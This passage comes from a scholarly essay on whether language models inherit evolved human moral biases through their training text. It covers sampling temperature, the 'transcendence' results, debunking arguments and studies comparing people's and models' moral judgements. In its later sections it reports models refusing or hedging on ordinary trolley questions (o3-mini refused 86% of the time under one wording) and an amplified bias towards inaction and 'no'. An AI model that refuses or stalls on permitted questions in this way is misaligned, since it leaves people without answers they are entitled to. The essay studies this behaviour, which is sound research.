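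new probability of *y* = *p*(*y*)^(1/*T*) / sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all options

Suppose that 60% of texts favour one of two verdicts and a model has learned this proportion exactly. At *T* = 1, the program leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model copies the division of opinion and gives the majority verdict 60% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the majority verdict's probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. As *T* approaches 0, the program picks the majority verdict almost every time.

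| Share of texts favouring the verdict | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 | *T* close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |

A low temperature favours common answers whether or not they are true. It therefore amplifies a distortion in the majority verdict and filters out one that affects only a minority.

Sharpening can remove the gap between two trolley judgements or magnify it, depending on whether a majority accepts both actions. In Awad's international sample, most people accepted the diversion and 51% accepted the push, a gap of 30 points. A model that had learned those proportions would nearly always endorse both at a temperature close to 0, so the gap would disappear. In the study of younger and older adults, the gap was a similar 38 points, but most people did not accept the push. At the same temperature,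 a model of that sample would nearly always endorse the diversion and reject the push, so the gap would grow to nearly 100 points.

In practice, the program draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, not a whole verdict, so different wordings of the same verdict compete. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer. Suppose that 60% of texts condemn an act, but a third of these call it "wrong", a third "immoral" and a third "unacceptable", while the other 40% all call it "fine". Lowering the temperature then favours the minority verdict. At *T* = 0.5 the model condemns the act only 43% of the time, and close to 0 it nearly always answers "fine".

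Whether an answer gives its verdict or its reason first also affects which verdict is more likely. Suppose that 60% of answers begin with "no" and continue with one of three equally common reasons, while 40% begin with "yes" and always give the same reason. At *T* = 0.5, the model begins with "no" 69% of the time. If the same answers put the reason first, and each reason begins with a different token, the model starts with a reason for "no" only 43% of the time. Putting the reason first makes "yes" the more likely verdict, even though the text expresses the same opinions in the same proportions.

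*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering the temperature on each token is different from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Sharpening whole answers would give "no" 43% of the time in either order. Karan and Du approximated whole-answer sharpening and found that it improved models' answers to mathematics, coding and science questions nearly as much as further training did, and sometimes more. In those subjects, the most likely answers are apparently often right. Whether that holds for a moral question depends on whether the writers make different errors or share the same one.

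Fine-tuning can also change how strongly a model favours a common answer, so even at a temperature of 1 the model may not reproduce the division of opinion in its training text. We would have to measure real models to know how much they narrow that division.

### When a model outperforms the people it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained by plain imitation can't do better than the best of the people it imitates. They call the people who produce the data "experts", whatever their skill. They assume that every expert answers the same kinds of question equally often and that the model has unlimited data. The model then learns the average of the experts' probabilities, so its average score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

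Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the model's most likely answer would. (Their temperature formula differs slightly from the one above but has the same limit as *T* approaches 0.) They treat always choosing the most likely answer as a majority vote among the experts, and prove that it beats the best expert in two cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. In the other, each expert knows one area and guesses at random elsewhere.

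Suppose ten experts each know a different tenth of a subject and answer questions that have four options. On any question, one expert gives the right answer and the other nine guess. The right answer gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and each wrong answer gets 0.225. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time over the whole subject, and so is a model that copies them at a temperature of 1. At a temperature close to 0, the model is nearly always right.

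Now suppose the nine who don't know share a misconception. They choose one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and each of the other three answers 20% of the time. The right answer gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, but the popular wrong one gets 0.36. Lowering the temperature reduces the model's accuracy from 28% to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, drawn from a database of about a billion games. The models learned to predict the next move without being told the rules or shown the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. They then rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish.

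At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not outplay the players it had learned from. The researchers suspect that its training games were too alike, and they found less variety in the moves of stronger players. For the model trained on players up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, mostly through large gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a critical position is often a good one.

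A mistake that most players at a given level make would survive this process, because the mistake would be the most common move. In chess, researchers can expose such mistakes by testing a model against an opponent, such as Stockfish, that plays better than the people the model learned from. No comparable test exists for a model's moral verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results concern removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

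Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that majority voting works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. They created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

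Abreu and colleagues concede that real non-experts "often share their misconceptions", so a majority vote can fail. But a model may still outperform its sources if people write more about what they know. For two experts, they prove that the model can do so only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to write more about it. In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

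This second route could filter out a shared moral error. Suppose 80% of people have a distorted view of some question and 20% do not. If everyone writes equally often, 20% of the text is right. If the minority write five times as much per person, 56% of it is right, and sampling at a low temperature will favour the correct verdict. Perhaps people who have thought carefully about a moral question write more about it. But people with strong feelings may also write more, and if evolution produced those feelings, the text will be more distorted than the population's views.

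Abreu and colleagues describe a third route, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knew together. In their test, a model reached 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model might likewise combine one writer's moral principle with another's facts, or find that two common judgements conflict. It is unclear whether making those judgements consistent would favour the truer one.

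### Information about moral truth

There is also a general limit on what any kind of processing can achieve. Take the chain

moral truth → human belief → text → model

and suppose that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality then gives

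*I*(truth; model) ≤ *I*(truth; text) ≤ *I*(truth; belief)

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that further processing can add information, but not information about something earlier in the chain. For instance, a model that answers partly at random produces new information that has nothing to do with morality.

Suppose that either answer to a yes-or-no moral question is equally likely to be true, and that a person's belief is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. The belief carries about 0.12 bits of information about the truth. If what the person writes misstates the belief 10% of the time, the text is right 66% of the time and carries about 0.08 bits. If the belief were unrelated to the truth, it would carry no information about it, and neither would the text or anything a model learned from the text.

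"Belief" here has to mean the beliefs of everyone who contributed to the text. A model can combine the knowledge of many people, as the chess models did, and so contain more knowledge than any one of them has without violating the inequality.

Information also differs from accuracy. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 30% of the time provides as much information as someone who is right 70% of the time, since one could reverse all their answers. Similarly, if a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too heavy, anyone who knows about the fault can work out a person's true weight. A constant shared error therefore needn't destroy any information, and the inequality doesn't rule out filtering it out. But it is hard to find the size and direction of the error without an independent measurement. A debunking argument might suggest the direction, but a model would still have to give that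 argument more weight than the many texts that repeat the error.

Moral truths raise a more basic problem for the inequality. If cruelty is necessarily wrong, as many philosophers think, the probability that it is wrong is 1. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that things that aren't random carry no information in Shannon's theory. The mutual information between a necessary truth and anyone's beliefs is therefore zero, even if that person is right about everything.

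To apply the inequality to such truths, we have to treat probability as somebody's uncertainty about what is true, as the jury theorems already do. The amount of information then depends on whose uncertainty it is. Someone who accepts Enoch's claim that survival is at least somewhat good will expect evolved beliefs to match the moral truth fairly often, and can learn from them. Someone who thinks that evolution and moral truth are unrelated will expect to learn nothing from them. Both can accept the inequality and still disagree about whether a model's verdicts are informative, because the inequality doesn't determine how much information the first link carries.

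The inequality also doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message contains its sender's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to argue that computation can create usable information. Finzi and colleagues add that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. A model might similarly work out unnoticed consequences of people's moral principles, and so teach readers something they could not have extracted from the text themselves. If the principles were distorted, though, the consequences could be distorted too.

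Finally, the chain leaves out the non-moral facts that writers record alongside their moral beliefs. Many moral verdicts depend on such facts. Suppose most writers think it is wrong to cause needless pain but accept a way of killing fish because they assume fish feel no pain. If the text also contains good evidence that fish do feel pain, a model could combine that evidence with the principle and reach a better verdict than most of the writers. It would have more information about the right verdict than their moral beliefs contained, but no more than the whole text contained. The evidence about fish would not show whether the principle about pain was true.

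## From evolved tendencies to the written record

The inheritance argument begins with two claims about people, and both need evidence. The first is that an off-track process explains why they hold some moral belief, and the second is that this belief then shapes what they write. Philosophers often grant the first claim for the sake of argument, but Dale (2022) observes in *The evolution of moral belief* that most of them, including debunkers, think the evidence for it is too thin. The few who have examined that evidence closely have mostly concluded that the claim is probably false.

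### How much of morality evolution explains

Dale defends a weaker claim, that natural selection explains most moral beliefs to a significant extent. According to his innate biases model, which he takes from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, people inherit a general capacity to pick up norms of any kind, including which way to skate round an ice rink, and a set of biases that make some norms easier to adopt than others. These biases have less content than Street's evaluative tendencies. Street thinks people experience a favour as calling for a favour in return, whereas Dale thinks they simply feel warmly towards someone who treats them well, and their culture turns the feeling into a norm.

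The two accounts predict different patterns across cultures. If people inherit tendencies as specific as those Street describes, societies should largely agree on particular norms. If people inherit only biases, societies should have norms about the same matters but differ over the details, and Dale finds that they do. Almost every recorded society prohibits incest, but the Bedouin of Arabia encourage marriage between first cousins, while some societies extend the ban to the whole tribe. Perhaps every society restricts harm, but many allow people to harm outsiders. In a study of 78 cultures, meat was the food most likely to be taboo, though the kind of meat varied. Dale suggests that these taboos stem from an evolved disgust that protected people from infection.

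Awad's trolley results show the same pattern. The dilemmas ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, but the gaps between them varied in size. An inherited bias against close-range violence would explain this, but so would a principle that many cultures worked out independently. Dale concedes that universality is imperfect evidence of an inherited tendency, since every known culture uses fire and nobody infers an instinct for using it.

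Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, disputes Dale's main example, incest. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim very rarely married or had sex with each other, although nobody had told them not to. The usual explanation, which goes back to Edvard Westermarck, is that people develop a sexual aversion to those they grow up with, who are normally their siblings, and that this aversion produced the taboo. Cofnas points out that the aversion is to childhood companions and concerns only one's own behaviour, whereas the taboo is about siblings and applies to everybody.

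Greene's explanation of the footbridge verdict has a similar gap, because recoiling from pushing a man is different from judging that nobody may push him. Dale's general capacity for norms might turn the recoil into the judgement. But that capacity would apply equally to a rule that somebody had imposed for other reasons, and Cofnas thinks most norms arose this way. In his view, biology shapes morality mainly by shaping what people want, and those with enough power then enforce norms that serve their wants.

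Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, doubts that anyone can tell which evolutionary history of morality is right. Joyce thinks moral judgement evolved because it strengthened people's motivation to cooperate. Isserow replies that emotions such as guilt could have done this without moral judgement. Joyce also says that morality requires language, but a group with language must already cooperate a great deal, so it would have needed the extra motivation less. Isserow argues against Street that moral judgements vary too much between cultures to resemble reflexes, and that Street leaves out the steps between an animal's pull to act and a person's considered judgement.

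A different history would help the realist. The biologist Francisco Ayala proposes that moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence, in particular the abilities to foresee consequences, rank outcomes and choose between actions. Selection favoured foresight because it helped people to make tools. If Ayala is right, people might use the same reasoning powers to discover moral truths, even though selection never favoured moral knowledge. Isserow also objects to this history, because Ayala neglects capacities such as empathy that humans share with other apes. She recommends suspending judgement on all of these histories and not assigning them definite probabilities. She thinks that not knowing whether our moral faculties are off track may itself be grounds for scepticism about moral knowledge.

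Isserow's objections are less damaging to Dale, who infers biases from norms that anthropologists can observe and needs few details about prehistory. But Dale's examples come from a few areas of life and don't show that biases explain *most* moral beliefs, so they support local debunking better than global debunking.

*Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) explains that the evidence a debunker needs also depends on the argument. Street's version requires evolution to have heavily influenced moral judgement, whether or not it could have gone differently. The philosopher Michael Ruse's version requires that humans could easily have evolved other moral beliefs. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss denies this. He argues that moral judgement could have evolved only in a species much like ours, with intelligent, highly social members and young that stay dependent for a long time,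 so Darwin's moral bees may be biologically impossible. Hopster notes that this reply weakens Ruse's argument but supports Street's, because it implies that biology strongly influences what people judge.

Hopster also describes how a realist might assess moral judgements case by case. Evolution may have had little to do with the belief that we should care about future generations. It probably shaped the belief that pain is bad, but that belief may still be true. Racial bias and moralised disgust probably have evolutionary explanations too, and ethicists typically regard the judgements they produce as mistaken. These two are therefore the safest tendencies to look for in a language model, since even many realists would call them distortions.

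### Whether moral change corrects evolved bias

Moral beliefs have changed a great deal over the centuries in which people wrote the texts that models learn from. Parfit thought that evolution had distorted humanity's earliest moral beliefs, but that people were overcoming the distortions. The philosopher Michael Huemer uses this kind of progress to argue for moral realism. Societies around the world have turned against slavery and torture and given women the vote. These changes came too fast for biological evolution to explain, and Huemer thinks they are too widespread to be a coincidence. He concludes that people came to recognise the truth of liberal values. If he is right, recent text should be less distorted than old text.

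Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth, partly through self-interest. Most people dislike being bullied and resist it when they can. No nomadic hunter-gatherer group that anthropologists have observed lets one man give orders to another. Farming then produced larger populations, with rulers and armies that were much harder to resist. When majorities regained political influence, they often demanded better treatment.

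The other part is empathy. As societies grow richer and suppress violence, people become more sensitive to suffering and care about more of those around them. Cofnas argues that natural selection explains human empathy without reference to moral truth, so moral beliefs that rest on empathy are open to debunking too.

This account fits the unevenness of the trend. Cofnas finds much wider support for equality within a society than for treating foreigners as equals. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought it spent too much on aid and 6% too little. Hopster adds that debunkers can point to how long people took to extend their sympathies to all nations and races, a delay that is hard to explain if people were grasping a truth.

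Cofnas says his account refutes only an argument for realism, not realism itself. Self-interest may also be a better guide to moral truth than he suggests. People who resist slavery know what it does to them, and if suffering is bad, they are responding to something that matters morally. But this reply, like Enoch's defence of beliefs about survival, starts from a moral claim.

If Cofnas is right, recent text can be less hostile to outsiders without being any closer to the truth, because empathy has grown stronger relative to group loyalty and both are evolved tendencies. A model that showed little in-group favouritism would then have learned the result of that shift. Anyone who claimed that the written record had filtered out a distortion would still need a reason to trust empathy more than group loyalty.

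### What survives retelling

People also pass on some kinds of content more readily than others. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, recruited 1,080 people in the UK to test stories with negative information, threats or disgusting details. For each kind of content, he ran 120 chains of three people. Half the chains began with a story that included that kind of content, and half with the same story but a neutral detail in its place. In one story, the likely source of a hospital outbreak was contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version the disease spread by touch. Acerbi and a second coder checked which of each story's nine to eleven pieces of information remained.

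People retained more of a story if it contained a negative or threatening detail. A disgusting detail made no clear difference, although disgust had helped stories spread in earlier experiments.

Acerbi then asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories online. Only the negative detail made them more willing, and it nearly doubled the odds. The threat had no clear effect, and the disgusting detail made people less willing to share anonymously.

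An effect of this size can add up. Suppose that people share a neutral story 20% of the time. Nearly doubling the odds raises this to about 32% for a negative story. If equal numbers of both start out and each must be shared three times to reach a website, about four negative stories will arrive for every neutral one. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a similar build-up in experiments with artificial languages, where chains of learners eliminated all the unpredictable variation from a language, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. A weak inherited bias could therefore strongly affect text before any model learns from it.

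The bias in Acerbi's experiments concerns what people talk about, not what they think is right. A society that tells many stories about murder doesn't approve of murder, and need not judge it more harshly than other societies do. Evidence about norms is more relevant. Cofnas reports that the philosopher Shaun Nichols compared etiquette rules from the Middle Ages and found that those against disgusting acts were much more likely than others to have survived to the present. So disgust may help a rule last, even if it doesn't do the same for a story about a hospital.

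How a story is transmitted depends on the speaker as well as the content. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had people hear a creation story in a high-prestige or low-prestige regional accent, and found that the accent's prestige was a significant factor. If this holds for moral claims in general, text will overrepresent the views of admired people relative to how many people hold them.

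### When a language model does the retelling

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran transmission chains on the model in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They used material from five earlier studies of people and ran five chains per study. In each chain, they asked the model to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps.

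The model kept the same kinds of content as people had. It preserved more negative than positive events, more social than non-social information, and more details that fitted gender stereotypes than ones that didn't. In one story a man "takes an old woman's bag", which could be help or theft, and the model mostly interpreted such ambiguous events negatively, as people had. In a report on running shoes, it kept the warnings about sprained ankles and dropped most of the rest. This last result is weak evidence of a bias, because the report was meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes, and a good summary would mention injuries.

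The model did not match people exactly. People remembered gossip no better than other social information, but the model favoured gossip. In the human study of stereotypes, the first people in each chain favoured details that broke the stereotype, whereas the model favoured stereotypical details from the start.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that evolution can't have given the model these biases directly. They infer that generations of people kept and spread some kinds of content more than others, and that this content then became common in the training text. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) similarly take the result as a sign that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory also exist in real-world culture.

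This is some of the most direct evidence that evolved tendencies can reach a model through text, but it leaves open whether evolution was the original cause. The same question arises with reasoning about rules. People are good at spotting who has broken a rule such as "you must be 21 to drink beer", but bad at checking a rule with the same logical form about birds and oranges. Dale cites this as evidence of an inherited capacity for norms. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that models trained to imitate human language also reason better about some contents than others, without any built-in mechanism for social reasoning. The models may have copied a pattern that evolution produced in people. But people also learn by imitation and may have learned the pattern from their culture, which would make it weaker evidence of an inherited capacity than Dale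 supposes.

Experiments with newer models have produced different results about what survives. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps, asking it at each step to pass on the important parts. They ran 100 chains for each of five emotions, starting each chain with a post about changing jobs that expressed the emotion. In a final step, they asked the model to write for a human reader. Another language model judged which emotion each text mainly expressed.

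| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The post written in disgust expressed moral condemnation, but after 100 steps 61% of the texts derived from it mainly expressed hope. Angry and anxious texts kept their tone until the model wrote for a person, when many of them also became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model had learned to treat being positive as part of being helpful. If so, the change comes from fine-tuning rather than from the human text.

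The study doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because it used a different model, a different instruction and different material. Models also don't always make text more positive. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of the text they summarised about 15% of the time, and one did so 34.5% of the time. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

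Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested arguments about whether a city should allow apartment buildings and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. When one text contained four arguments, the model kept 25% of the key content of those that people tend to find persuasive and 14% of the content of the others. When each argument had its own text, the difference nearly disappeared. Repeated summarising may therefore favour the moral arguments that people find convincing, whether or not they are sound.

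Such changes now affect the training text too. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) notes that models write or help to write a growing share of online text. Future models will learn partly from these retellings, in which moral condemnation may be milder than in the human originals.

### Why a corpus is not a sample of belief

A corpus is the collection of text that a model learns from. Acerbi and Stubbersfield put the corpus for the version of ChatGPT they tested at about 45 terabytes, including web pages, books and Wikipedia. Even a perfect record of the opinions in a corpus would not be a record of what people believe.

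One reason is that some people write far more than others. Writing appeared after farming, so the egalitarian bands that Cofnas describes left no texts. For most of history since then, few people could write, and many who could belonged to or served a ruling class. Cofnas notes that powerful people have often promoted a moral duty to respect hierarchy. Far more people write today, but some post online every day while others never post, and people in rich Western countries probably contribute more than their share.

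People also write about only a small part of what they believe. Acerbi's participants would have shared 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends. How often a moral view appears in text depends partly on how much people argue about it, so beliefs that nobody questions may hardly appear at all. Few people write that it is wrong to trip up a stranger, but philosophers have written whole books about runaway trolleys, a situation almost nobody will ever face.

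What people profess also differs from what they do. Where their public ideals are closer to the moral truth than their private conduct, the text they write will be less distorted than they are. George Washington supported abolition in principle but kept slaves all his life, though his will provided for their freedom after his wife's death. A model that learned from his statements of principle would learn a better morality than he practised.

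Public writing can also be worse than what people privately feel. At Christmas in 1914, British, French and German soldiers left their trenches and sang carols together while newspapers at home vilified the enemy. A corpus of those newspapers would exaggerate the hostility that many soldiers felt. Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap between belief and text by assuming that people are always better, or always worse, than what they write.

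Finally, the record contains attacks on evolved intuitions. A model has to learn something about Singer's argument to predict a page of it well, which gives the model material for criticising a distortion as well as for repeating it. Some of the most influential criticism came from outside philosophy. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which Cofnas describes as the best-selling book of the nineteenth century after the Bible, turned readers against slavery by making them feel for the people who suffered under it. If Cofnas is right about empathy, the novel used one evolved tendency to overcome others.

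## Experiments that put the same moral cases to people and to models

Putting the same moral cases to people and to models tests what the models have inherited more directly than examining a corpus does. A corpus is a poor record of what people believe, so its contents can't settle the question. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models and found that the models resembled people more closely in some experiments than in others. Later studies have similarly found that some human tendencies are stronger in models, some are about as strong, and a few are weaker, and that models have at least one bias that people lack.

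### Tendencies that are stronger in models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Parents may show it if they refuse a vaccine over a small risk, leaving their child exposed to a more dangerous disease.

In Study 1 of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

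Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models endorsed doing nothing in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't fully explain the difference, because it gives no reason to avoid actions that break no rule.

Study 2, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas, and the models again showed the omission bias. Study 3, with 491 participants, used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models still favoured inaction, but according to Dolan the human participants did not.

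404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the need to act affected models' choices about helping others far more than people's. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

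Cheung and colleagues can call the models' omission bias "amplified" because people show the same bias in many other experiments. But people barely showed it in the everyday dilemmas that the models were also given, so on those cases alone, the models' bias looks closer to a new one.

The preference for inaction also does not appear in every case. GPT-4o, one of the models in Study 1, endorsed diverting the trolley every time Himmelreich described the scene, even though diverting it is an action that kills someone. Perhaps GPT-4o has learned the usual answer to a famous dilemma and falls back on inaction in less familiar ones.

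People also tend to judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver for the same harm. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do so too. They wrote a new crash story, so that the models could not have memorised people's answers to it. When a car suddenly changes lanes, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The delivery vehicle has a human driver in one version and drives itself in the other. The researchers asked 259 people in China to rate blame from 1 to 10, and had each model do the same in 117 chats per version.

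| Respondents | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the machine | Gap in points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of the ratings. On this measure, GPT-4's bias is five times as strong as people's, and GPT-3.5's is twice as strong. But one model's answers to a repeated question vary much less than the answers of many people, so the model's gap is divided by a smaller number. The gap in rating points is the better guide to how much a respondent's judgement depends on who was driving. GPT-4's gap in points is only about twice the human one, and GPT-3.5's is smaller than the human one.

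It is unclear whether the tendency is a distortion. Chu and colleagues point out that people may reasonably hold a new technology to a higher standard. The question about the machine also covered its manufacturer, so part of the gap may come from a readiness to blame companies. Evolution can't have selected for an attitude to driverless cars in particular. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how judgements pass from people to models than about any belief that debunkers attack.

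Models' preferences about species membership are among their most widely measured moral preferences, thanks to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the scenarios into text and put them to four models. The models' preferences mostly ran in the same direction as people's but were more uncompromising. A sequel, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), covered 52 models, with between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios for each.

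They measured how much a feature changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varies between scenarios. For example, a preference of 60 points for humans over pets means humans' chance of being spared is 60 percentage points higher than pets'. The table gives rounded figures for people and three OpenAI models, with later versions representing GPT-3.5. A minus sign marks a preference in the opposite direction.

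| Preference, in points | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | 20 | over 90 | 90 |
| Women over men | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 60 | 50 | over 50 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 20 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o prefer humans to pets much more firmly than people do. Favouring the majority answer can make a model's preference firmer without changing what it has learned about animals. The preference also differs from the belief that François Jaquet traces to tribalism. Someone might save a person rather than a dog because the person has longer to live or would leave a grieving family, and these scenarios can't distinguish such reasons from a bare preference for one's own species.

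Human text alone doesn't determine the strength of the preference either. Early versions of GPT-3.5 favoured humans by about 70 points and later ones by about 20. OpenAI released these versions within a year of each other, so changes in fine-tuning seem a more likely explanation than changes in what people had written.

### Tendencies that are about as strong, or weaker

Some human tendencies appear in models at close to human strength. GPT-4o favoured the larger group by about 70 points, within 10 points of the human figure. In Chu's new crash scenario, people rated the machine 0.74 points more causally responsible than the human driver, and GPT-3.5 rated it 0.72 points more.

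*A moral Turing test* found that even two early GPT-3.5 models preserved the order of people's trolley judgements. The size of the gap is much harder to establish. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) reports a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's in the trolley problem and similar dilemmas.

Some claim that reasoning before answering makes newer models less averse to pushing. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, endorsed both pulling the lever and pushing more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich repeated their experiment with later models. In the lever case, the difference came from the prompt, which named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o often refused or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scene or asked whether pulling the lever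 was permissible, all four models in the study endorsed it almost every time.

The footbridge finding partly held, since only the two reasoning models endorsed the push when the prompt described the scene. But o3-mini endorsed it 71% of the time with that prompt and only 2% with the original, when it refused 86% of the time. o3's rate fell from 43% to 9% when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible. With that wording, GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, endorsed pushing most often. Reasoning may weaken the aversion to pushing, but these results don't establish by how much, or that it does so in general.

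Other tendencies look weaker in models. People in the Moral Machine favoured the young over the old by 50 points, GPT-4o by 20 and later versions of GPT-3.5 by almost nothing. In Cheung's collective action problems, models were more altruistic than people. If, as some debunkers argue, evolution has made people give too much weight to their own interests, the models' greater altruism would be a case of filtering.

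However, a model gives up nothing when it recommends saving water, while the people in the study could imagine having to go without water. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the models' altruism comes from fine-tuning for helpfulness, and warn against reading it as a sign of deeper moral reasoning.

Findings of weakness in models' moral judgement are also the most open to the objection that they depend on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased models' answers. Just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" substantially changed the answers. They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements are untenable.

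This is too sweeping for the strongest preferences. Suppose a model favours humans over pets by 60 points, as people do, when it considers the characters, but in half the scenarios it ignores them and picks Case 1. If humans and pets appear equally often in each position, the measured preference will be 30 points. A bias towards one position can therefore make a model seem to have filtered out a human tendency that it has kept. But it can't easily produce a preference of over 90 points, because a preference that large means position alone decided at most a tenth of the scenarios.

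So the objection barely weakens the finding that GPT-4 strongly favours humans over pets, at least under the wording Takemoto used. But it makes the weak preferences for youth, and GPT-3.5's weak preference for humans, much harder to interpret. It could also affect findings about inaction. In Takemoto's example, Case 1 is to drive straight on and Case 2 is to swerve. If the scenarios always kept that order, a model that tended to choose the first option would appear biased towards inaction.

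*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording, options and rating scales that people had received, to keep the comparison direct. But a format that has little effect on people may have a large effect on a model, so even identical questions can produce differences in the answers that have nothing to do with morality.

### A bias that people lack

Studies 2 and 3 also showed a bias towards answering "no". The researchers asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite, for example whether someone was in the wrong for doing something and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. A consistent respondent would judge the behaviour the same way whichever question they got. 404 Media reports that the wording shifted people's answers to the Reddit dilemmas by 4.6 points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

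The bias also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and found that they lean towards "no" instead, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. When the researchers replaced neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" in English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This is hard to explain as a bias inherited from people, who tend to say yes.

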